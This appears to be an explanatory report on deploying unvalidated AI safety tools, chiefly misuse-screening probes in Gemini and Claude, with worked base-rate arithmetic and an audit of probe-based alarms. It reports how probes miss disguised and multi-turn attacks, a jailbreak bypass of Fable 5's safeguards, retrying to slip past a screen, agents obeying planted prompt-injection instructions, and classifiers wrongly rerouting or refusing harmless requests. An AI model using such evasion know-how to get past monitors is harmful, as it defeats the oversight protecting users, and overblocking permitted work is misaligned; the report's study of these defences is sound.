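# Using AI safety tools before they are validated

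## Safety tools that are used before they are validated

Developers and outside testers use AI safety tools to find out what an AI model can do, monitor what people ask of it and inspect what goes on inside it. Many of these tools are new. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood" in its *Technical primer* (2026). Developers use the tools anyway, often with a capability caveat, a written statement of what a tool cannot show or should not be used for.

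The question is whether a developer may use a probe, a classifier or an evaluation of unproven reliability before it meets maturity criteria, if the developer writes down its limits and restricts it to a role in which its result can trigger only limited actions. Maturity criteria are the evidence a tool must have before anyone may rely on it in a given role. Until a tool has been properly tested, the people using it don't know whether it is excellent or worthless.

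Developers are under some pressure to use safety tools before they are validated. A common way to monitor a model is to read what it writes, including its reasoning, but models have begun to need written reasoning less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason Anthropic sees growing urgency in deploying tools that inspect a model's internal states directly.

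### Probes, classifiers and evaluations

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's activations for some property, such as whether a request is harmful. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from a request before it starts to reply. To build a probe, developers collect and label requests with and without the property, record the activations each one produces, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The probe adds very little computation because the model already has to compute the activations to answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

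A probe is one kind of classifier, which is any program that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. Another typical kind is a second language model that is given the user's request and instructed to decide whether it seeks help with an attack. This model uses the text of the request rather than the first model's activations. It is also expensive to run, and Kramár and colleagues note that if it is about as capable as the model it monitors, checking every conversation could double the cost of the service.

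An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (from before February 2025) describes one that borrows its format from hacking competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, called the "flag", in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. A machine can score the test because the model either returns the flag or doesn't.

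Probes are part of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Other interpretability methods try to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer, or to find internal signs of deception that would not show in its outputs.

### Validation for a particular role

Validation is evidence that a tool performs as claimed, on the cases and in the role for which people use it. Medicine has the most settled vocabulary for this. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines validation as a process to establish that a tool's performance is acceptable "for its intended purpose". Analytical validation covers technical performance, such as accuracy under a fixed procedure, and expressly excludes usefulness. Clinical validation covers whether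 the tool identifies or predicts the thing of interest. Clinical utility, a separate entry, is the conclusion that using the product leads to better health or to useful information.

The same split applies to a probe for cyberattack requests. A developer can show that the probe separates two sets of labelled examples, which is a technical result. Whether the examples labelled harmful resemble what real attackers type is a separate question. Even if they do, the probe could still be useless, for instance if attackers rephrase a request until it gets through.

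Regulators therefore approve a tool for a specific use. According to the FDA, the "context of use" for a biomarker (a measurable sign of a biological process) should include a short statement of what the marker is and what it is for, and a full description of the conditions under which that use holds. One category of biomarker can have several contexts of use. A comparable context of use for a misuse probe might be ranking English-language requests to one named model for review by a second classifier, as long as nobody retrains the model. This would not cover using the probe to justify a ban or applying it to next year's model.

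*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) holds that a benchmark or judge is valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its results, and that evidence for one use doesn't validate another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, found that only about half discussed whether the benchmark was valid and that nearly all had a weakness somewhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, reports that only 16% of these articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It adds that repeatability is weak evidence of validity, since a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering only part of what it is supposed to measure.

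That review left out tests that companies build and release without peer review, so it isn't evidence of how good the developers' own safety evaluations are.

### Five roles, by how much rests on the result

If validation is always for a particular role, we need to distinguish the roles. The least demanding is shadow use, which means running a tool on real cases and recording its results without acting on them, so a mistake only wastes some computing time.

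At the next level, a flag only triggers a slower and better check, so a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. The AI Security Institute arranged its testing this way. It started with automated tests that take a few days, and a worrying or surprising result triggered longer tests with human experts.

The stakes are higher when a result is used to add a safeguard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sketch a monitor that watches a model's internal workings as it writes. If an answer looks suspicious, the monitor stops the model partway through and calls for human review, and the user gets a standard refusal instead. A false alarm therefore denies a user a legitimate answer. This matters a good deal in computer security, because defenders ask questions very like those attackers ask.

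Blocking a user because of the tool's result goes further, since the user may lose access to something they depend on, may never learn why, and may have no way to appeal.

The stakes are highest when a result is used to clear a model for release, because that one decision exposes everyone the model might affect. The supporting evidence is typically a failure to find danger, such as a test of dangerous capabilities that the model failed or a search for problems that turned up nothing. The AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but still thought them well worth running.

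### Precautionary use and clearance use

Independently of this ordering, a tool's results can be used for precaution or for clearance. Precautionary use means using a result only to add checks or safeguards, while clearance use means using it to remove checks or declare something safe. Anthropic's use was precautionary when it applied its stricter set of safeguards to a model because it was "unable to rule out" that the model needed them. Dropping safeguards because the same test found nothing concerning would have been clearance use.

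When a tool is used as a precaution, the main problem is false alarms, which waste resources and annoy people with legitimate business. When it is used for clearance, the main problem is misses, which are harder to notice because no one re-examines a case that raised no alarm. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that looks for a "deception circuit", a set of internal components that produces deceptive behaviour, in 30% of a model's computations and finds none. Because the circuit could be in the other 70%, they recommend that the team report only that it found no circuit in the part it searched, not that none exists.

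It isn't always obvious whether a developer is using a tool as an extra precaution or as grounds for skipping another check. Kramár and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a probe screens every request and sends only the doubtful ones to a classifier that takes more compute. Low-scoring requests pass without further review. This adds a check if nobody screened requests before, but if the classifier used to read every request, it removes that check for most of the traffic, and the classifier can no longer catch what the probe misses. The AI Security Institute's tiers of testing raise the same difficulty, because a quick test can either trigger a longer one or excuse a model from it. The institute considered it an open scientific question how far lower-tier results can stand in for higher-tier ones.

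### What a flag is worth

Four measures recur whenever people argue about these tools. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Both describe the tool on cases whose true nature the tester already knows, whereas the person who receives a flag has the opposite problem: here is a flag, so how likely is it to be right? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. If *p* is the proportion of true cases among everything the tool sees, then

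positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

The numerator counts correct flags and the denominator counts all flags. As *p* shrinks, harmless cases outnumber true ones by so much that even a small error rate among the harmless cases produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

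| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 (0.9%) are correct. The share is this low because harmful requests are very rare, not because the tool is faulty. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with the detection of AI-generated images and video, applies the formula to a detector with the same error rates. In that example, 1 item in 100 is synthetic, and about 48% of flags are correct. By the standard of *Adversarial Pragmatics*, applying a tool at a new base rate is a new use, which needs its own evidence.

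A tool that catches more errors can be worse for the person who has to read its flags, because it may also raise more false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect references that an AI had made up. If 2% of references are made up, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the made-up references, but fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct, compared with 2% if references were flagged at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer made-up references than GPT-5.1 but raised far fewer false alarms, so its flags would be more than twice as likely to be correct.

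A tool whose flags are wrong 99 times in 100 may well be useful as a first screen. A reviewer who picked 10,089 requests at random would expect to find one harmful request, while a reviewer who read the 10,089 flagged requests would find 90. A classifier that is too expensive to run on a million requests might be affordable for the one in a hundred that are flagged. If this second classifier had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, which a person could sort through in a few days. Independence is probably too optimistic an assumption, though, because both classifiers may well flag the same odd-looking but harmless question from a security engineer. Even with independent errors, the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 harmful requests.

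The tool is useless as grounds for a ban because, if each request came from a different person, the developer would ban 111 innocent users for every guilty one. For even half the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, and showing that it had would take extensive testing. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 independent harmless cases without one false alarm. For 0.009%, the tester needs around 33,000, and the cases have to resemble the real traffic. Any difference between the cases a tool was built on and those it is used on, known as distribution shift, can invalidate the result.

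AUROC, the fourth measure and the one that research papers on probes tend to put first, hides all of this. It is the probability that a tool scores a random true case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

with *S*⁺ the score of a true case and *S*⁻ that of a harmless one, so that a tie counts as half a success. The tool in the example gives only two scores, flag and no flag. It ranks a pair correctly when it flags the harmful request and leaves the harmless one alone, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. It ties with probability 0.108. The AUROC is therefore 0.945, a figure that would look very respectable in an abstract. The formula contains no base rate, and no threshold at which somebody has to act.

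This arithmetic assumes the error rates are known, but for an unvalidated tool they are guesses. If the true false positive rate were 5%, the review pile would grow to about 50,000. Shadow use would easily reveal that mistake, because when harmful requests are this rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of traffic the tool flags is close to its false positive rate. Sensitivity is harder to check, because catching 90 harmful requests instead of 45 barely changes a pile of ten thousand, and the requests the tool misses are not in the pile.

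Only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged requests were harmful, largely because 99.99% of all requests were harmless to begin with. We can't assume the same about new models when deciding whether to release one, because nobody knows what proportion of them are dangerous, so there is no value of *p* to put into the formula.

### Where to look for evidence

AI developers must now decide whether to use safety tools before they are validated. Misuse probes run in Gemini and Claude, and researchers have checked whether probes with good scores make usable alarms. Interpretability findings and dangerous-capability evaluations affect decisions about releasing whole models, so they can be used to clear a model as well as to justify precautions. Many of these cases are too recent for anyone to know how the early use turned out.

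Older cases make up for some of that. OpenAI released a detector of AI-written text to the public with warnings about its reliability, so its release tests whether a caveat restrains downstream users, the people who act on a tool's result without having built or tested it. In medicine, companies sold COVID-19 antibody tests before regulators had reviewed them, during an emergency and when few people had yet had the disease. Under accelerated approval, which is much more orderly, the FDA allows the sale of a drug for a serious disease when evidence makes a benefit reasonably likely, and has required a confirmatory study afterwards to show whether the benefit is real. Police face recognition comes closest to a purely restricted role because, under the written rule, a match is only a lead, but the officers who receive the match have the power to arrest.

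## Activation probes that screen for misuse in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both run activation probes on the requests people send to their models. They have published test results for these probes, including poor results, so we can compare how well the probes work with how much the companies rely on them.

### How a probe scores a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of activations. Kramár and colleagues used the lists from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token, then averages the scores over the whole request:

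score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n* + *b*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*₁ is the list of activations for the first token, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant.

To find good weights, the developer starts with arbitrary ones and uses them to score a set of labelled requests. An algorithm measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Kramár and colleagues ran through their examples 1,000 times. The language model doesn't change during this process. The developer then uses a separate set of requests to pick a threshold, and the probe flags any request that scores above it.

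*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computing a probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. But a probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so an update to that model can make the probe unreliable.

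### Why there is a second classifier behind the probe

Anthropic's first system of this kind used separate language models, not probes, to check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 and added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model.

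In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to screen for misuse with less computation. They trained probes on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and needed almost no extra computation. The researchers compared them using a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

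A probe that good is still worse than a large classifier, so they also tried the two together, with the large classifier deciding on whatever the probe flagged. The cost of screening is then

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the probe, *c*₂ is the cost of the large classifier and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the probe sends on. (Harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill.) Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the large classifier costs as much as the main model, and the probe sends on 5% of requests. Screening then adds 5.1% to the cost of the service, compared with 100% if the large classifier checked everything. In the tests, this arrangement cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

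Since a flag now leads only to another check, the developer can also set the probe's threshold low and miss fewer harmful requests.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cautioned that a probe might do worse against someone who targets it directly, partly because it is built into the model under attack. Their test set included attacks written by red-teamers, people whom a developer asks to break its safeguards, but those people were attacking other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. An attacker who learns to fool the probe also avoids the large classifier entirely. The study was good evidence that probes save money but much weaker evidence that they stop determined attackers.

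### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

A probe that averages over a whole request can miss harmful text when the request is long. If someone puts 50 tokens of harmful instructions into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, those 50 tokens make up one part in 18,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. An attention probe, which also takes an average but learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

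The obvious remedy is to score an input by its worst passage instead of its average one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had done this by taking the highest value of a running average that gives the newest token half the weight. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe with this rule missed under 2% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of ordinary long inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about computer security. Long inputs are prone to false alarms because they contain hundreds of thousands of chances for a harmless passage to score high.

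Kramár and colleagues chose a design between these extremes. It slides a ten-token window along the input, takes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average as the score. This makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a false alarm and keeps a short harmful passage from being lost in the average. They also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After trying about 2,500 designs, it produced one that performed about as well as theirs.

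Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe learned only from short inputs, which makes its results on long ones more impressive.

The tests were fairly demanding in other ways. No request appeared in more than one of the sets used for training, for choosing the threshold and for the final test. The researchers also made the sets differ on purpose. For instance, they chose the threshold using ordinary requests that had nothing to do with coding, then tested the probe on ordinary coding requests, which look more like hacking. These are the error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier:

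| | Linear probe (average) | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful, missed** | | | | |
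| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

(A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safeguards.)

The selected probe fixed the problem with long inputs. It still missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and more than two in five of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Flash missed about half as many of each kind, but it raised more false alarms on legitimate security questions.

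Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by combining these errors into one number. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, since nearly all traffic is harmless. On this measure Flash had an error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. The researchers call the performance comparable in one place, which seems right, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. These figures don't support their claim elsewhere that their probes are better than language models. The weighting also matters a good deal, since a developer who cared more about missed attacks would prefer Flash, based on the bottom rows of the table.

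They then combined the probe with Flash. The pair beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide enough that the true order could be different. The probe classifies requests with very high or very low scores by itself, and Flash classifies only those in between, so a request with a very high score is treated as an attack without a second check. This design relies on the probe more than Anthropic's does, where the large classifier checks everything the probe flags.

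These findings informed the probes that Google put into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they suspect that doing so may be impossible. They studied only what users send, so they don't know how well a probe would catch a harmful answer as the model writes it. Several results were too noisy for them to recommend one design over another.

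An attacker facing a probe that misses 42% of disguised attacks can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. Failed attempts would leave flags, though, and a developer that looks at accounts as well as single requests could notice them. Compared with no monitoring, the probe makes attacks harder and burdens everyone else very little. The case for using it would be much weaker if Google had dropped a better check to make room for it, or had released a more dangerous model because of the probe.

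### Claude's probe in a month of shadow use

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Anthropic's newer system, which guards against the same kinds of weapons as the 2025 version. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing its answer, using activations from all the model's layers. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

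The probe has to be used with the classifier because the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions. An earlier worry about two-stage screening was that both stages might make the same mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone.

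Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's flags would have ended in a refusal. The probe works well as a first screen, but it would be intolerable if it refused every request it flagged.

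The researchers compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%. This overstates the probe's benefit, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. A two-stage system with no probe refused 0.036%, slightly better than the final system. The probe did clearly reduce the computing required. The final system needed about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without a probe, and a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on every exchange.

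Shadow use can't measure misses, so Anthropic relied on red-teamers to look for them. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Red-teamers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new system, the lowest rate of any system in the study, but the numbers are small. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without a probe. If the new system were no better than that one, and the attempts were of similar quality, they would still have found one weakness or none about half the time. The comparison with the oldest design, which had 13 in 695,000, is more convincing, but chance would still produce a result this good about one time in nine.

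Participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme found no universal jailbreak for the system without a probe, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether testers find a jailbreak therefore depends on their skills and resources as well as on the system's security.

Anthropic has since used the same arrangement for a different danger, cyberattacks. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 checks every request for signs of an attack and passes on any it flags. If the system classifies the exchange as a risk, an older model answers instead.

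### Sending a flagged request to a weaker model

Anthropic first used this response on a large scale with Claude Fable 5. In April 2026 it had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that defend important software. It wanted stronger safeguards before offering a similar model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that it released such a model, Fable 5, less than three months later.

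Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted partners, but it has more classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

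A session can contain many requests, so we can't compare that figure directly with the 0.05% of requests that the weapons classifiers would have refused, though the difference is large. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thought that a 0.38% refusal rate and the extra computing had limited how far Anthropic could use its first system. Fable's classifiers interrupted a much larger share of people's work, but Anthropic could accept this because most of those people still got a competent answer.

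Anthropic made the classifiers stricter because the penalty was milder. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. An attacker who finds a small gap in the defences is likely to end up in this band, where there is little to gain. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch. It also sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, because it was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough.

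Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question later got a normal answer. Anthropic tells security professionals on its help page to expect frequent switches. The safeguards that justified the release also made it harder for outsiders to check the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus.

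Rerouting also does not help with requests that the classifiers miss, which still go to the full-strength Fable 5. Anthropic had evidence that such misses would be rare. An outside testing programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

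Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

Anthropic described the bypass as minor. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same piece of code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The episode shows how much the release depended on the screen. A false alarm gave a user a slightly worse answer, but everyone lost access to the product for nearly three weeks after one reported miss, which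 may have been harmless.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

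At first sight this is hard to square with June, when Anthropic judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The two decisions fit together if we separate what a screen does to a single request from what it does for a release. When a classifier sends a biology question to Opus, that is precautionary use, and it can afford to be wrong often. But Anthropic also relied on the classifiers as its reason for offering the public a model with abilities it had withheld in April. That is clearance use, and here the misses matter most. A rough way to write the harm that a release adds is

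added harm = *A* × *m* × (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

where *A* is the number of serious attempts at misuse, *m* is the share that get past the screen, *h*₁ is the average harm from a successful attempt with the new model, and *h*₀ is the harm the same people could do with tools they already have.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing, in effect, that *h*₁ − *h*₀ was close to zero for that bypass, because weaker models could do the same thing. This difference will usually be larger for a more capable model. If it grows tenfold, *m* has to fall to a tenth to keep the added harm the same. A screen that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more capable one, even if its performance hasn't changed.

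The pause is evidence of what Anthropic's leadership believes, but it doesn't prove that the existing filters were failing. "Improve" might also mean fewer false alarms, since Anthropic had admitted at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards were stricter than it would like. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as making sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, which sounds more like a worry about missed misuse.

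It is hard to show that *m* has fallen tenfold. Red-teaming on the scale used for the weapons classifiers could barely distinguish one generation of the system from the next, and shadow use doesn't measure misses. A developer can instead reduce *A* by giving the model only to organisations it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The screen then faces fewer attempts to get past it, because most of the people who would try don't have access.

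## Why a good test score may not make a reliable alarm

Google and Anthropic tested their misuse probes with set thresholds, so their results include false alarms and misses. Research papers on probes more often report an AUROC, which does not depend on choosing a threshold. In 2026 Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, published an audit of what can be concluded from such a score. It mainly covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, and alarms that might stop an agent or call in a person.

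### Three claims about a probe

The weakest claim is that a model's activations contain information about the property in question. A probe shows this if it ranks new cases well and nobody adjusted it after seeing those cases.

A stronger claim is that the probe adds to what a monitor could detect from the text alone. To show this, a researcher has to compare the probe with a competitive text monitor that is given the same text at the same moment, and find an improvement larger than chance would explain. The comparison matters because a model computes its activations from text. If *O* is everything the model has read and *A* is its activations, then *A* = *f*(*O*), and any rule that uses *A* is also a rule that uses *O*. The probe would therefore add nothing to a perfect text monitor. Real text monitors are far from perfect, so a probe can still help, but its success doesn't prove that it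 has found an intention hidden from anyone who reads the text.

To support the strongest claim, that the alarm is valid, the developer has to define what counts as one case and choose a threshold using separate data. They then have to show on new data that false alarms stay within the limit, with enough true cases to measure how many the alarm catches. The developer must check that the data used to set the threshold resemble the cases the alarm will be used on, and state the burden each alarm creates. Gao also required the alarm to catch at least 80% of true cases. This figure was fixed before the thresholds were tested, and Gao doesn't present it as a universal standard.

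Acting on even a valid alarm might not improve anything. Gao cites research in which a program predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but intervening on its predictions could make the agents less successful. The audit therefore treats the benefit of acting on an alarm as a separate question.

### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may take many steps to finish one task, and a probe may check every step. If each check has a false alarm rate of *p*, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task with *n* checks is

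1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an alarm has a 5% false positive rate per check and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks that involve ten checks and 64% of those that involve twenty. To interrupt only 5% of harmless ten-check tasks, a developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% per check.

Checks within a task are probably not independent, since the same odd phrase in the agent's instructions could affect all of them. With ten checks per task and a 5% false alarm rate per check, the share of tasks with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if false alarms never occur in the same task. To learn how often the alarm will interrupt people's work, a developer therefore needs to count the tasks that have false alarms, because even a precise rate per check isn't enough to work it out.

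### The 59-case minimum

Suppose the developer wants no more than a share *α* of harmless tasks to set off the alarm, and accepts a probability *δ* of setting the threshold too low. The most cautious method is to run *m* harmless tasks and put the threshold at the highest score that any of them gets. This fails if all *m* tasks happen to score below the level that a share *α* of harmless tasks exceed. The probability of that is (1 − *α*)ᵐ, so the developer needs (1 − *α*)ᵐ ≤ *δ*, or

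*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, both *α* and *δ* are 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 harmless tasks. With the same confidence, a 10% limit requires at least 29. The tasks have to be independent, so running one task ten times doesn't count as ten tasks. They also have to be similar to those the alarm will be used on.

These minimums make it possible to set a threshold, but they don't guarantee that the alarm will catch anything. With only 59 harmless cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, and many true cases may score below it. More harmless cases allow a lower threshold. One of Gao's tests had 372, and setting the threshold at the twelfth-highest score was enough to certify a 5% limit.

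### Results of the audit

Gao applied these standards to four tests. The first two rows below are for a probe combined with a text monitor, and the last two are for a probe alone. The "5% setting" is the threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

| What the monitor had to predict | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | False alarms at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
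|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Whether an agent using a web browser will fail | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two tests, adding the probe clearly improved detection. At the 5% setting, the text monitor alone caught 38% of high-stakes requests and 61% of refusals. The probe helped more with high-stakes requests, where the text monitor was weaker because it used only patterns of words. For refusals, the text monitor also had forecasts from a larger language model. About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor still caught 71% of refusals when Gao left those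 requests out.

Both monitors fell short of Gao's 80%. This shortfall would matter a great deal if the alarm were the only defence, but much less if it were used just to select requests for a second check.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a message. Gao ran each test case ten times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and scored the agent's activations just after it read the planted text. The agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 38 cases. A probe that averaged the activations ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting.

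This can happen because AUROC gives every comparison between a harmful and a harmless attempt the same weight, and most of those comparisons may be easy. An alarm with a low false positive rate depends on the hard ones, because its threshold has to be above nearly all the harmless scores, and each case had up to ten chances to produce an unusually high score.

The probe Gao had chosen in advance as the main one for this test had a different problem, which was too many false alarms. At the 10% setting, it caught 20 of the 38 cases but also flagged 14 of 75 harmless ones, or 19%. If the data used to set the threshold had matched the test data, a result this bad would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The model and the code stayed the same, so a change in the tasks was apparently enough to push false alarms over the limit.

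Results also differed between applications. At the 5% setting, all the correct alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The text monitor wrongly flagged 14% of harmless Slack cases, compared with 3% of harmless cases overall. A company that used the agent mainly in Slack would have had a false alarm rate much higher than 3%.

For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the alarm threshold, and even a 10% limit on false alarms required 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm. Its false alarm rate was zero, but Gao rightly didn't count this as a success.

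Choosing the probe with the best AUROC can produce a worse alarm. Gao retrained the refusal probe to focus on low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, obtained after Gao had seen the test data. At the 5% setting, the same approach reduced the share of refusals caught from 72% to 57%.

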